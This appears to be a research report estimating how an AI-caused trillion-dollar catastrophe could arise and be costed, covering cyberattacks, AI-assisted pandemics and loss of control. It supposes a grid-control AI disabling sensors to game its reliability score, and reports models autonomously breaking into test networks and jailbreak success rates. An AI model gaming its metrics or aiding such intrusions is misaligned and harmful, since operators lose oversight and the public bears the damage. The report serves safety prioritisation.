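# Trillion-Dollar AI Catastrophes: What Could Cause One, How the Damage Is Estimated, and What It Means for Safety Priorities

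## What a trillion dollars of damage means

A trillion-dollar AI catastrophe is a single event, or a connected chain of events, that artificial intelligence (AI) helps cause and that does at least one trillion US dollars of damage. None has happened yet. Candidates include a pandemic engineered with an AI system's help, a cyberattack on software that much of the economy runs on, and an AI system that its operators can no longer stop. Insurers, AI researchers and lawmakers each study part of the subject, and they do not all mean the same thing by "damage". An insurer and a macroeconomist can correctly calculate totals for the same event that differ by a factor of about twenty.

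A trillion dollars is a small part of the world economy. The world produced $111.6 trillion of goods and services in 2024, according to the International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), so a trillion was about 0.9% of a year's output. For 2026, the IMF projected $126.3 trillion in April, and its October figure, which appears in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), is above $128 trillion. By either figure, a trillion is now just under 0.8% of a year's output, or roughly three days' worth. It will be about 0.6% by 2031 if output reaches the $158.4 trillion in the April tables. As output grows, partly through inflation, a fixed threshold of one trillion dollars gets easier to cross each year, even if the events themselves get no worse.

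### One blackout, several totals

Suppose that a dozen power companies run their grids with the same AI system, and that during a cold January it sends wrong commands to all of them. Transformers burn out, and a large region goes without reliable electricity for weeks. The blackout destroys $60 billion of equipment and other property, and 8,000 people die. Insurers pay out $45 billion. Over the next five years the economy produces $850 billion less than forecasters had expected. (All these figures are invented.)

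Direct loss is the harm the event itself causes: deaths, injuries, destroyed property, stolen money and the cost of repairs. UNDRR's *Economic loss* (2017), an entry in the glossary of the UN's disaster risk office, uses a narrower definition of direct economic loss that covers only physical assets such as homes, factories, power lines and crops, which would make it $60 billion here. PreventionWeb (2015), a UN site on disaster risk, includes human lives among direct losses, so the total depends on the dollar value assigned to a life. Destroyed property and repairs are mostly the same loss, since analysts usually value a burnt transformer at what it costs to replace.

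Indirect loss is the output and income that people lose after a disaster, for example when a factory stands idle or a supplier in another country gets no orders. UNDRR notes that these losses are often delayed, can fall outside the disaster area and are hard to measure. PreventionWeb's *Direct and indirect losses* summarises evidence from individual countries indicating that indirect losses can exceed direct ones, especially where an economy is slow to recover.

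The usual way to put a number on indirect loss at this scale is GDP at risk, where GDP (gross domestic product) is the total output of an economy. The Cambridge Judge Business School (2016) defines it as the cumulative loss of global GDP over the first five years of a crisis, relative to what economists had expected without one:

GDP at risk = (expected GDP − actual GDP) in year 1 + the same gap in year 2 + … + the same gap in year 5

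The yearly gaps for the blackout might be $400 billion, $220 billion, $120 billion, $70 billion and $40 billion, for a total of $850 billion. More than half of that comes after the first year, so the speed of recovery matters about as much as the size of the first shock. It can matter far more. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers at the Cambridge Judge Business School projected five-year losses from $3.3 trillion to $82.4 trillion, depending on the recovery. They measured these losses against $507 trillion of expected output in 19 leading economies. A trillion dollars is 0.2% of that output, a shortfall that would be hard to distinguish from ordinary forecasting error without already knowing that a disaster had happened.

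Andrew Coburn, chief scientist at the Cambridge centre that developed the measure, describes it as a constant yardstick for comparing threats as different as earthquakes and cyberattacks. But it measures damage as lost GDP, and a death lowers GDP only by the work the person would have done. Destroying a house barely lowers GDP, and rebuilding it raises GDP.

Lloyd's, the London insurance market, works with Cambridge on scenarios of this kind and publishes two figures that are easy to confuse. Its "5-year economic loss" is the GDP lost if the event happens, averaged over three levels of severity. Its "expected economic loss" is that sum multiplied by the probability of the event within five years. If the blackout had a 2% chance of happening, its expected loss would be $17 billion, and a reader who saw only that number would never guess that it described a near-trillion-dollar disaster. (The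 glossary also calls the expected loss an "average annual loss", which does not help, since the probability covers five years.)

Insured loss is the part of the damage that insurers pay for. It is a poor measure of a disaster's total size, because most of the damage from a new kind of event may be uninsured. Adding it to the other figures would count the same damage twice, since an insurance claim for a burned transformer only moves the loss from the power company to its insurer.

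| Measure | Total for the imagined blackout |
|---|---|
| Insured loss | $45 billion |
| Direct loss, property only | $60 billion |
| Direct loss, with deaths at $14.2 million each | $174 billion |
| Output lost in the first year | $400 billion |
| GDP at risk over five years | $850 billion |
| Property and GDP at risk together | $910 billion |
| Property, deaths and GDP at risk together | $1.02 trillion |

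The blackout reaches a trillion dollars only in the last line, which is open to objection because it counts some of the damage twice. A transformer's value comes from the electricity it will deliver, so the value of a destroyed transformer overlaps with the output lost for want of that electricity. The size of the overlap is hard to estimate, and published totals often leave readers to work it out. It doesn't matter for an event that causes ten trillion dollars of damage, but it can determine whether an event near one trillion crosses the threshold, and the first event to cross may well be close to it.

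### Putting deaths into money

The $14.2 million in the table is a value of a statistical life, which is used to convert deaths into money. Economists derive it from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying, so it isn't the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their chance of death by one in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average.

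US agencies use such values to judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The $14.2 million figure above comes from the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) and has been in force since March 2026. One trillion dollars equals about 70,400 deaths at that value, and about 110,000 at the department's figure for 2012, $9.1 million. The department raised its figure to match rising prices and incomes.

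The health department's central estimate is almost the same. Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, sets it at $14.1 million, but with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high one of $21.5 million. That is more than a threefold range inside one agency's guidance. There is also some reason to suspect that the research behind such figures runs high. The economist W. Kip Viscusi, in *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life*, found that the estimates which reach publication are a skewed selection, and that the average falls to $8.1 million after a correction for this. (His dollars are those of an earlier year, so the gap from today's official values is smaller than it looks.)

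| Value of one life | Deaths that equal one trillion dollars |
|---|---|
| $21.5 million (health department, high) | 46,500 |
| $14.2 million (Department of Transportation) | 70,400 |
| $10 million (a round figure) | 100,000 |
| $8.1 million (Viscusi's corrected average) | 123,000 |
| $6.6 million (health department, low) | 151,500 |
| $50,000 (a very low value, for comparison) | 20 million |

If each death is valued at the health department's low figure, the deaths in the blackout come to $53 billion instead of $114 billion, and the total falls back below $1 trillion, to $963 billion.

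Some of the choices behind these values are ethical, such as whether the value of a life should depend on age, and data can't settle them. A notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, cites an argument over a Consumer Product Safety Commission proposal to value a child's life at double an adult's. Viscusi objected that there was "no sound rationale" for doing so. The health department also publishes a value per year of life, which is $611,000 when future years are discounted at 3%. By that method, a person with ten years left counts for about $5 million, and a disease that killed mostly old people would have to kill close to 200,000 of them to reach a trillion dollars.

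Differences in income are harder to handle. Kearsley raises the value of a life over time in step with real earnings. Applying the same rule between countries would value a life in a country with a tenth of American income at about $1.4 million, so it would take about 700,000 deaths there to reach a trillion dollars, compared with 70,000 in the United States. The rule would rarely if ever give a value as low as the $50,000 in the table, which corresponds to an income about 280 times lower than the American one. But a plague that killed half a million people in a poor country could still fall short of a trillion dollars, which is a good reason to report deaths separately as well as counting them in the dollar total.

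The method also fails for catastrophes as large as human extinction. What people pay for tiny reductions in risk reveals little about the value of preventing the death of a whole population. Eight billion lives at $14.2 million each come to about 900 years of world output, which nobody could pay. That figure has no clear meaning, although the conversion is rough but usable for a catastrophe near one trillion dollars.

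### Why a fall in share prices is not damage

AI news has taken about a trillion dollars off the value of shares at least twice. On 27 January 2025, after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek announced that it could build capable AI with fewer and cheaper chips, the chip designer Nvidia lost 17.3% of its market value in a day, nearly $600 billion. A newsletter article, *AI panic costs more than $1 trillion, raises new questions about safety* (2025), loosely estimated that the loss across all affected firms may have been over $1 trillion. In early February 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a tool for legal work such as reviewing contracts, and investors sold shares in software companies that they thought AI might replace. *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI’s path* (Ford and Reinicke, 2026) reported that the software stocks in one investment fund had lost almost $1 trillion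 in seven days.

Some people do count this as harm. By April, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* had put the year's fall in software stocks at $2 trillion and listed it as proof that "AI havoc is no longer theoretical". By that measure, the first trillion-dollar AI catastrophe has already happened without most people noticing.

It seems wrong to count a fall in market value as damage. A company's market value is its latest share price multiplied by the number of its shares, and the price reflects what buyers currently think its future profits are worth. When buyers change their minds, the market value changes even though the company has the same staff, code and customers as the day before. In February 2026 the software makers ServiceNow and Salesforce had not missed their earnings targets, as Ford and Reinicke point out, and had not told investors that they were losing customers because of AI. Even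 if the pessimists are right, much of what shareholders lose goes to somebody else. For example, cheaper AI hurts a firm that sells expensive chips but saves money for everyone who was going to buy them.

UNDRR lists a "negative impact on stock market prices" among the indirect losses a disaster can cause, but it defines indirect loss as a decline in economic value added that follows from physical destruction or from human and environmental impacts. No such destruction or impacts preceded the market falls of January 2025 and February 2026. When they do come first, as in the blackout, power companies' shares fall because investors expect the lost output, so adding that fall to GDP at risk counts the same loss twice.

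A market fall can still lead to damage. Ford and Reinicke report that more than $17.7 billion of loans to US technology companies fell to distressed prices in the four weeks to 5 February 2026. If lenders then refuse credit, and sound firms close or dismiss workers as a result, the output those firms would have produced is a real indirect loss. The total should include that lost output but not the fall in share prices that set it off.

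Stolen money is harder to classify, because theft also moves wealth without destroying it. Counting it as direct loss is a convention, but a sensible one, since the victims are poorer and, unlike shareholders, never agreed to bear the risk.

### What makes a catastrophe AI-caused

AI could contribute to the same blackout in different ways. If saboteurs used an AI model to write the code that broke into the grid, the cause would be misuse, which is deliberate harm by people using an AI system. If the grid controller misread a frozen sensor and sent commands that would have been right if the reading had been correct, the blackout would be an accident. If the controller had learned in training to aim for a high reliability score, and it disabled the sensors that would have lowered the score, the cause would be misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did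 not intend. The wrong commands might also have done little harm if the companies had not put off replacing their old transformers for ten years, in which case AI would be one cause among several.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish misalignment from accidents in a similar way, calling the accidents "pure malfunctions". They argue that these might still occur occasionally even if researchers completely solved misalignment. Either misalignment or a malfunction could lead to loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

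Stix and colleagues compared definitions of loss of control from research, law and international statements and found no consensus, in particular on whether the loss must be permanent. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities for AI safety, requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. The definition in a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would include any system that operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. If the power companies switched the controller off after an hour, when the transformers had already burnt, the incident might well count as loss of control under the bill but would not under the Singapore Consensus.

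Which event counts as the first trillion-dollar AI catastrophe depends heavily on how much AI must have contributed to it. The loosest rule is that AI played some part. As more offices, laboratories and criminals use AI for ordinary work, nearly every large disaster will meet that rule, so it will no longer distinguish AI catastrophes from others. The strictest rule, that AI was the only cause, would exclude almost everything, since someone has to build and connect even a runaway system. A middle rule is to count events that would not have reached a trillion dollars without AI. This fits the way people usually talk about causes, but nobody can observe what would have happened without AI. Saboteurs who used AI, for example, might otherwise have found another way in a year later and done half the damage.

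For events that happen mostly by chance, probabilities can partly solve the problem of attributing them to AI. Suppose the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic were 0.2% without AI and 0.3% with it. Then one third of such pandemics, (0.3 − 0.2) ÷ 0.3, would be due to AI. Epidemiologists use the same calculation, called the attributable fraction, to estimate how many lung cancers are due to smoking. It works for a large number of cases, but the first trillion-dollar catastrophe will be a single case, and no one will be able to tell whether it would have happened without AI.

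Present records would not help much in the argument. In *Mapping the unknown*, written for the consultancy Oxford Economics, Alfi and Cone (2026) say that nobody knows the full cost of AI incidents because there is no consistent way of tracking them. Public databases rely partly on volunteers' reports, and companies describe their AI risks to investors in general terms. Alfi and Cone propose a scheme that separates the cause of an incident from its direct and indirect costs and records the type of AI involved. It covers only US finance, and they have not yet tried it out with people in the industry.

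### Whether small harms add up

In this report, a catastrophe must be one event or one connected chain of events. A million frauds of a million dollars each add up to a trillion dollars, but if unrelated swindlers commit them using whatever chatbots are available, they are a serious social problem rather than a catastrophe in this sense.

Lloyd's faces a version of this question when it adds up losses across countries. It sums national losses from a pandemic into a global total, because a pandemic spreads from one place to the rest of the world, but it does not do this for volcanic eruptions, because that would assume many volcanoes erupt at once. Losses count as one event if they share a cause. By that standard, a faulty update to one AI model that ruins 50,000 firms in the same week is a single event, however small each firm's loss. Losses are called correlated when they strike many firms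 at once because the firms all depend on the same system. Correlated losses are the most plausible way for modest failures to add up to a trillion dollars.

The hard case lies in between. Imagine a subtle flaw in a widely used model that costs each of 100,000 companies $10 million over three years before anyone notices. The damage totals a trillion dollars and has one cause, but it didn't happen on any particular day and quite possibly never made headlines. One reasonable test is whether a single repair at the start would have prevented all of the harm. The flawed model meets this test, but the million swindlers and slow changes such as the loss of jobs to automation do not. Those slow changes also bring gains to other people that a count of damage would leave out.

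### No single estimate yet

There appears to be no published estimate that covers the likely cause, date and probability of the first trillion-dollar AI catastrophe together. People have mostly worked on parts of the question separately. Stix and colleagues arranged twelve loss-of-control scenarios by severity, using economic impact as a proxy, and expressly gave no probabilities. Forecasters tend to estimate the chance of a disaster defined by deaths or by the end of human control. Lawmakers have set thresholds in dollars or deaths without estimating how soon anything might cross them. Lloyd's scenarios do combine cost with probability, which shows that it is possible, though for a hazard like extreme weather there is a long record to draw on.

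A full estimate would need, for each kind of event, the yearly chance that AI causes one costing at least a trillion dollars. If those chances were small, steady and independent of each other, the probability that the first catastrophe is of a given kind would be that kind's yearly chance divided by the sum of them all. With invented chances of 0.3% for cyberattacks, 0.2% for pandemics and 0.1% for loss of control, there would be a 50% chance that the first is a cyberattack. The calculation does not depend on the size of the worst case, so a kind of event that often does a little over a trillion dollars of damage is likelier to come first than one that could end civilisation but seldom happens. The chances will not stay steady, however, while AI systems keep getting more capable.

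## Cyberattacks and failures of shared digital systems

When a digital system fails, most of the damage usually comes from other services that depend on it stopping. The failure starts with a flaw or an attack and spreads to machines that run the same software or are connected to the same trusted network. Services such as card payments or hospital admissions stop, and the firms and households that need them lose output until someone restores the system. If card payments fail for an hour, shops lose hardly anything because shoppers pay cash or come back later, but if the failure lasts two weeks, shops can't pay suppliers, suppliers can't pay wages, and fresh food rots in warehouses.

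The world economy produces about $346 billion of output a day in 2026. To destroy a trillion dollars of output, an outage would have to stop a tenth of world production for 29 days, or a hundredth for more than nine months. If firms later made up half of the lost work, the outage would have to last twice as long.

### Attacks and accidents

In an accident, nobody is trying to make things worse. The engineers who sent out a faulty update know what they changed, can withdraw it, and can expect the repair to hold. Attackers who get into a system can wait for the worst moment, destroy the backups, and come back after the repair. But an accident can spread faster than most attacks, because a faulty update reaches every customer through a channel they already trust, while attackers usually have to break in first.

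AI adds a kind of accident that is harder to notice than a crash. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 80% of business deployments of advanced AI depend on just three companies' models. In a hypothetical case, one of these companies releases an update that makes its model misread the currency on one invoice in 500. The systems keep running, and thousands of firms pay wrong sums for weeks before accountants notice. The total loss could be small, but the latest backups would contain the same wrong records, and unlike after a crash, firms would have no clear point from which they could safely restore their data.

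### A priced attack on payments

The best-known estimate of a trillion-dollar cyber event comes from Lloyd's (2023) and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, which modelled a deliberate attack on a major payments system at three levels of severity, with effects across 107 countries. They measured losses as GDP at risk, so the estimate excludes stolen money and repair costs except where these reduce output.

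| Severity | World output lost over five years | Probability within five years | Equivalent chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2 trillion | 3.32% | 0.67% |
| Severe | about $9 trillion | 0.50% | 0.10% |
| Extreme | $16 trillion | 0.12% | 0.02% |
| Any of the three | $3.5 trillion (weighted average) | 3.94% | 0.80% |

The yearly chances and the severe loss follow from the published figures by arithmetic. The $3.5 trillion is an average weighted by probability, so the severe loss, X, has to satisfy

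(3.32 × 2.2 + 0.50 × X + 0.12 × 16) ÷ 3.94 = 3.5

which gives an X of about $9.1 trillion. Multiplying $3.5 trillion by 3.94% gives the expected loss, which Lloyd’s rounds to $140 billion.

Even the mildest level costs more than $2 trillion, so if the model is right, the chance of a trillion-dollar attack on payments is the full 3.94% over five years. But Lloyd's presents 3.32% as the chance within five years and also labels it "1 in 30-year", which is inconsistent. A 3.32% chance over five years means about one such attack in 150 years, while one attack in 30 years would mean a five-year chance of about 16%. The two readings differ by a factor of about five, which is enough to change whether cyberattacks look likelier than pandemics. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* repeats both the 3.32% and the "1 in 30-year" label,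 and adds that the modellers don't consider the scenario likely.

*Counting the economic cost*, a Lloyd's page about the same scenario, describes a shock that falls in the first year and a world economy that recovers fully by the third. It puts the mildest loss at $2.3 trillion instead of $2.2 trillion. The modellers looked at how much each country depends on online shopping, financial services and financial markets. The United States alone loses $1.1 trillion, while China loses $470 billion and Japan $200 billion. North America and Europe together bear about three fifths of the total, and Africa loses $42 billion.

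None of these figures comes from an observed attack of this kind. Lloyd's says there are few precedents or public databases, and its estimates will change as the threat does. The scenario dates from October 2023 and no newer version seems to exist, so its probabilities can't reflect AI capabilities developed since then.

Financial authorities have started to prepare for AI cyberattacks. Seers (2026), in *AI-Driven Cyber Risk Is Top Concern for Global Financial Stability, Watchdog Says*, reports that in August 2026 Andrew Bailey called AI's effect on cyber risk the most immediate concern for global finance. Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. In October the finance ministers of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, approved exercises to rehearse AI cyberattacks on banks. Sellers (2026), in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks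 on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, notes that the planned scenarios closely resemble catastrophes that insurers have modelled for years. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) describes a similar idea in Britain, and the US Treasury already asks insurers to price an attack on data centres and a cloud provider. The G7 and British plans have not yet produced a public estimate of losses.

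### How far real events fall short

NotPetya, released in June 2017, is still the usual example of a cyberattack that got out of control. Hackers whom the American and British governments identified as Russian military put a destructive program into an update of Ukrainian accounting software. Within hours it had spread far beyond Ukraine and crippled companies such as the shipping line Maersk and the drugmaker Merck. *The Untold Story of NotPetya, the Most Devastating Cyberattack in History* (Greenberg, 2018) reports a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in damage.

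On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by sending its customers a faulty update. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Parametrix, which analyses cloud outages for insurers, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, so the worldwide loss must have been larger.

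In the third case, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, and the FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). Binance's investigation found months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool, Futurism reported in November.

People disagree about how much AI mattered in the Binance theft. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the tool belonged to Binance, that hijacking it was the only new step, and that the rest needed no AI. That seems fair, but it doesn't settle whether the theft counts as AI-caused. AI made little difference if the thieves could have got the same access through an employee's account. But if the tool had powers that no single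 employee had, the theft might not have happened without it, even if the attackers had no special AI of their own.

| Event | Estimated loss | What the estimate covers | How many times larger a trillion dollars is |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | Damage worldwide | 100 |
| Binance theft, 2026 | $6.3 billion | Stolen cryptocurrency | 159 |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | $5.4 billion | Large American companies, except Microsoft | 185 |

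The estimates probably miss some of the output that customers and suppliers lost. Even if the NotPetya figure were tripled to allow for this, a trillion dollars would still be about 33 times as much.

### What would have to be different

A theft can't exceed what the victim holds, and no cryptocurrency exchange is known to hold close to a trillion dollars. A larger version of the Binance theft could therefore cause a trillion dollars in damage only if it set off a wider financial crisis. Events like the other two could in principle cause much larger losses.

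A future outage could do more damage than the CrowdStrike update by crashing more computers. Microsoft estimated that the update hit less than 1% of Windows computers. The loss from a wider outage would grow more slowly than the number of crashed computers, because CrowdStrike's customers include many airlines, banks and hospitals, where a crashed computer costs far more than one at home. If the loss had instead grown in proportion, a crash of every Windows computer would have cost at least $540 billion, and an outage twice as long would have cost about a trillion.

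The outage could also last longer. Firms get through the first days on inventory, cash and goodwill, so the tenth day of an outage can cost more than the first. Physical damage can prolong an outage because engineers can restore software from a copy but may wait a year or more for a large transformer. Lloyd's and the Cambridge centre have also modelled a solar storm, which could cause losses on this scale without an attacker. Insurance Post's *Lloyd’s predicts potential $2.4trn extreme space weather loss* gives a range from $1.2 trillion to $9.1 trillion over five years. The average is about two thirds of the figure for the payments attack.

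Recovery could also fail, as it nearly did after NotPetya. Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. According to Greenberg, this was possible partly because one copy of the directory that controlled its network survived at an office in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the machine holding it offline before the attack. The other copies were connected to each other, and the malware wiped them all. Without the power cut, rebuilding might have taken much longer.

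AI may make recovery harder. In the tests behind RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one AI model used the progress another model had already made inside a system, which saved time and money. If a company cleans up only part of an intrusion, the next attacker may get in faster and more cheaply than the first.

A cyberattack would do a hundred times as much damage as NotPetya if it hit five times as many victims, kept them offline five times as long and caused four times the daily loss per victim. These factors tend to rise together. Specialists who rebuild networks are scarce, so when more companies' networks go down at once, each company waits longer for help.

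### What AI changes

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help, as Trout and colleagues describe. The US Treasury Secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve called leading banks together that month to discuss it, according to Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026). The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the model found 10,000 critical flaws in one month. Finding a flaw is only the first step of an attack, and defenders also need to find flaws before they can fix them.

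The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, tried Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network. The task has 32 steps and would take people about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version succeeded in six of ten attempts. In three of ten attempts, that version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no earlier model had done. The company network was small and weakly defended, without the defensive tools that real networks often have or anyone trying to stop the intruder.

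By December the institute had a much harder test. Its simulated network, Zero Energy, belongs to an imaginary company that does sensitive research, and the designers followed many standard defensive practices and left no deliberate way in. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed. That was 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, puts the median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra at 15.4 hours and $168. (The five hours of the headline were its fastest run.)

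If attackers could repeat that result against 10,000 company networks, they would spend only about $1.7 million on the model. NotPetya relied on one piece of shared software to reach many victims. With an AI system that works out a new route into each network, attackers could hit many companies at once even if those companies have little software in common.

But the test shows less than this about real attacks. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists its limits:

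- The testers had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses in public versions.
- The network ran automatic protection, but no people or AI systems watched for intruders and responded.
- One of Windows' own protections was off, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked security fixes from September 2026 onwards.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than the designers intended.
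- The models only had to obtain one administrator's credentials. They did not have to stay hidden, stop a service or destroy anything.

The network's small size could have biased the result either way. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a network without cloud systems or real users has fewer ways in but is also easier to navigate. The institute considers the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since more money, better software around the model or a skilled human partner could improve it. That is right about the ability to break in, but the test didn't measure the ability to cause a long outage, so it provides no floor for that.

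The lack of defenders is probably the most important of these limits. The security company Irregular, which tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, found large gains over GPT-5.6 Sol in finding and exploiting flaws, with the average success rate rising from 85% to 100%. The success rate for evading detection barely changed, from 51% to 52%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that misuse of the model could be a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This seems somewhat at odds with the result on Zero Energy, which its builders also call hardened. The setup error and the missing defenders may explain part of the difference.

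Safeguards also make misuse harder, though far from impossible. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky. Stolen or freely downloadable models would have no such monitoring.

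### Weaknesses in cryptography

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Banks, phones and software updates often rely on the same few cryptographic methods, so a serious flaw in a widely used method would affect the customers of many companies, not just one. Repairing it would mean replacing the method in each system separately.

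The severity of these weaknesses is not public. The companies told the US government about them and say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) relays that the National Security Agency wanted further work limited to a small team coordinating with it. The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announces no pause, but says they have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks.

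In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Her argument is strong if other groups are close to making the same discoveries. Outsiders can't use the findings to estimate a probability or a dollar figure without knowing which methods are weak and how much work an attack would take.

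### The case for a lower estimate

Payment systems are hard to bring down all at once. Lloyd's calls its scenario an extreme outcome because most payment companies run their own software and share few dependencies. They routinely deal with corrupted data and local outages. Strict rules also keep card payments, stored data and lending between banks separate. This segmentation makes it hard for an intruder in one part of a network to reach the rest.

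Defenders can also use AI. In November, Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, adds that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks on such flaws. The AI Security Institute also spent two weeks using AI models to search a test version of its research platform for weaknesses. The models found several real ones, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users, and staff fixed them.

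Fast recovery would limit the damage from attacks that aren't prevented. An attack that stopped 5% of the world economy would cost about $17 billion a day and take 58 days to destroy a trillion dollars of output. If companies had backups that the attackers couldn't reach and restored their services in a week, the loss would be about $121 billion, which is still twelve times the damage from NotPetya.

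These defences only work once a company installs them, and many companies run old equipment for which no fix exists. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A defender who lets an AI agent change a live hospital network has to worry about breaking it, while an attacker doesn't.

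By late November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had also seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-driven attacks on real networks (Martin, 2026). None of them exploited new weaknesses, so ordinary precautions should still stop many. *Cyber chief* (NCSC, 2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

The strongest argument for a lower estimate is that defenders might detect the attack, but this argument also has the least evidence behind it. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, sent its own hackers against two critical infrastructure organisations. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that they gained far-reaching control in both, and only one security team detected and contained the first intrusion. Two cases prove little. If each of ten payment companies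 independently had an even chance of missing an intruder, the chance that all ten would miss it would be about one in a thousand, and a company that detected it could warn the others. If the attack took 15 hours, as GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run did, the others would have to receive the warning and act on it within that time.

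## Pandemics made with AI help

Of the possible causes of a trillion-dollar AI catastrophe, a pandemic has the clearest precedent, at least for the size of the damage. COVID-19 would have cost more than a trillion dollars even if it had been ten times milder, while the most damaging cyberattack on record would have to be a hundred times worse to cost that much. AI had no known part in COVID-19, so the precedent can't show how likely somebody is to start a pandemic deliberately with an AI system's help. Most of the disagreement is about that likelihood.

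### What COVID-19 cost

In January 2022 the IMF projected that by the end of 2024 the world would have produced $13.8 trillion less than forecasters had expected before the pandemic. GDP at risk is the same kind of measure. Another global figure, $15 trillion, is about 9% higher, which could be due to a different pre-pandemic forecast, a longer period or a later year's prices. Spread evenly over five years, $13.8 trillion is about $1 trillion every four months, though the losses came faster than that in 2020.

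The IMF's figure leaves out most of the cost of the deaths. One estimate of the direct health-related losses in the United States alone is over $10 trillion. That is large relative to the world's lost output, since the country has only about 4% of the world's people. The main reason is the dollar value placed on each life. About 1.2 million Americans died. Valuing each death at the Department of Transportation's current $14.2 million gives a total of $17 trillion, while using Viscusi's corrected average of $8.1 million gives $9.7 trillion. Most of the dead were old, so valuing their remaining years of life instead, at roughly $5 million for a person with ten years left, would lower the total to about $6 trillion.

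Lost output and the dollar value of deaths can be added together with only a little double counting (a dead worker's lost output is in both). Analysts can choose whether to add them, and doing so means a smaller outbreak could cost a trillion dollars. The World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021. The third row below assumes an average value of $2 million per death, which allows for most countries being much poorer than the United States.

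| What the total includes | Cost of COVID-19 | Share of COVID-19 that costs a trillion dollars | Deaths at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output, IMF figure | $13.8 trillion | 7.2% | 1.1 million |
| World output, higher figure | $15 trillion | 6.7% | 1 million |
| World output (IMF) and deaths at $2 million each | $43.8 trillion | 2.3% | 340,000 |
| American health losses only | $10 trillion | 10% | 120,000 Americans |

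Damage probably doesn't shrink in proportion to deaths, although the table assumes it does. Economists usually put the cost of the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a related disease, at around $40 billion, although it killed only 774 people. That is about $52 million per death, and at that rate an outbreak would cost a trillion dollars after about 19,000 deaths. Seasonal flu can kill more than half a million people in a year, yet airports stay open. Lost output depends heavily on how frightened people are and how governments respond. A new disease that somebody had released on purpose, and might release again, would presumably frighten people more than flu does.

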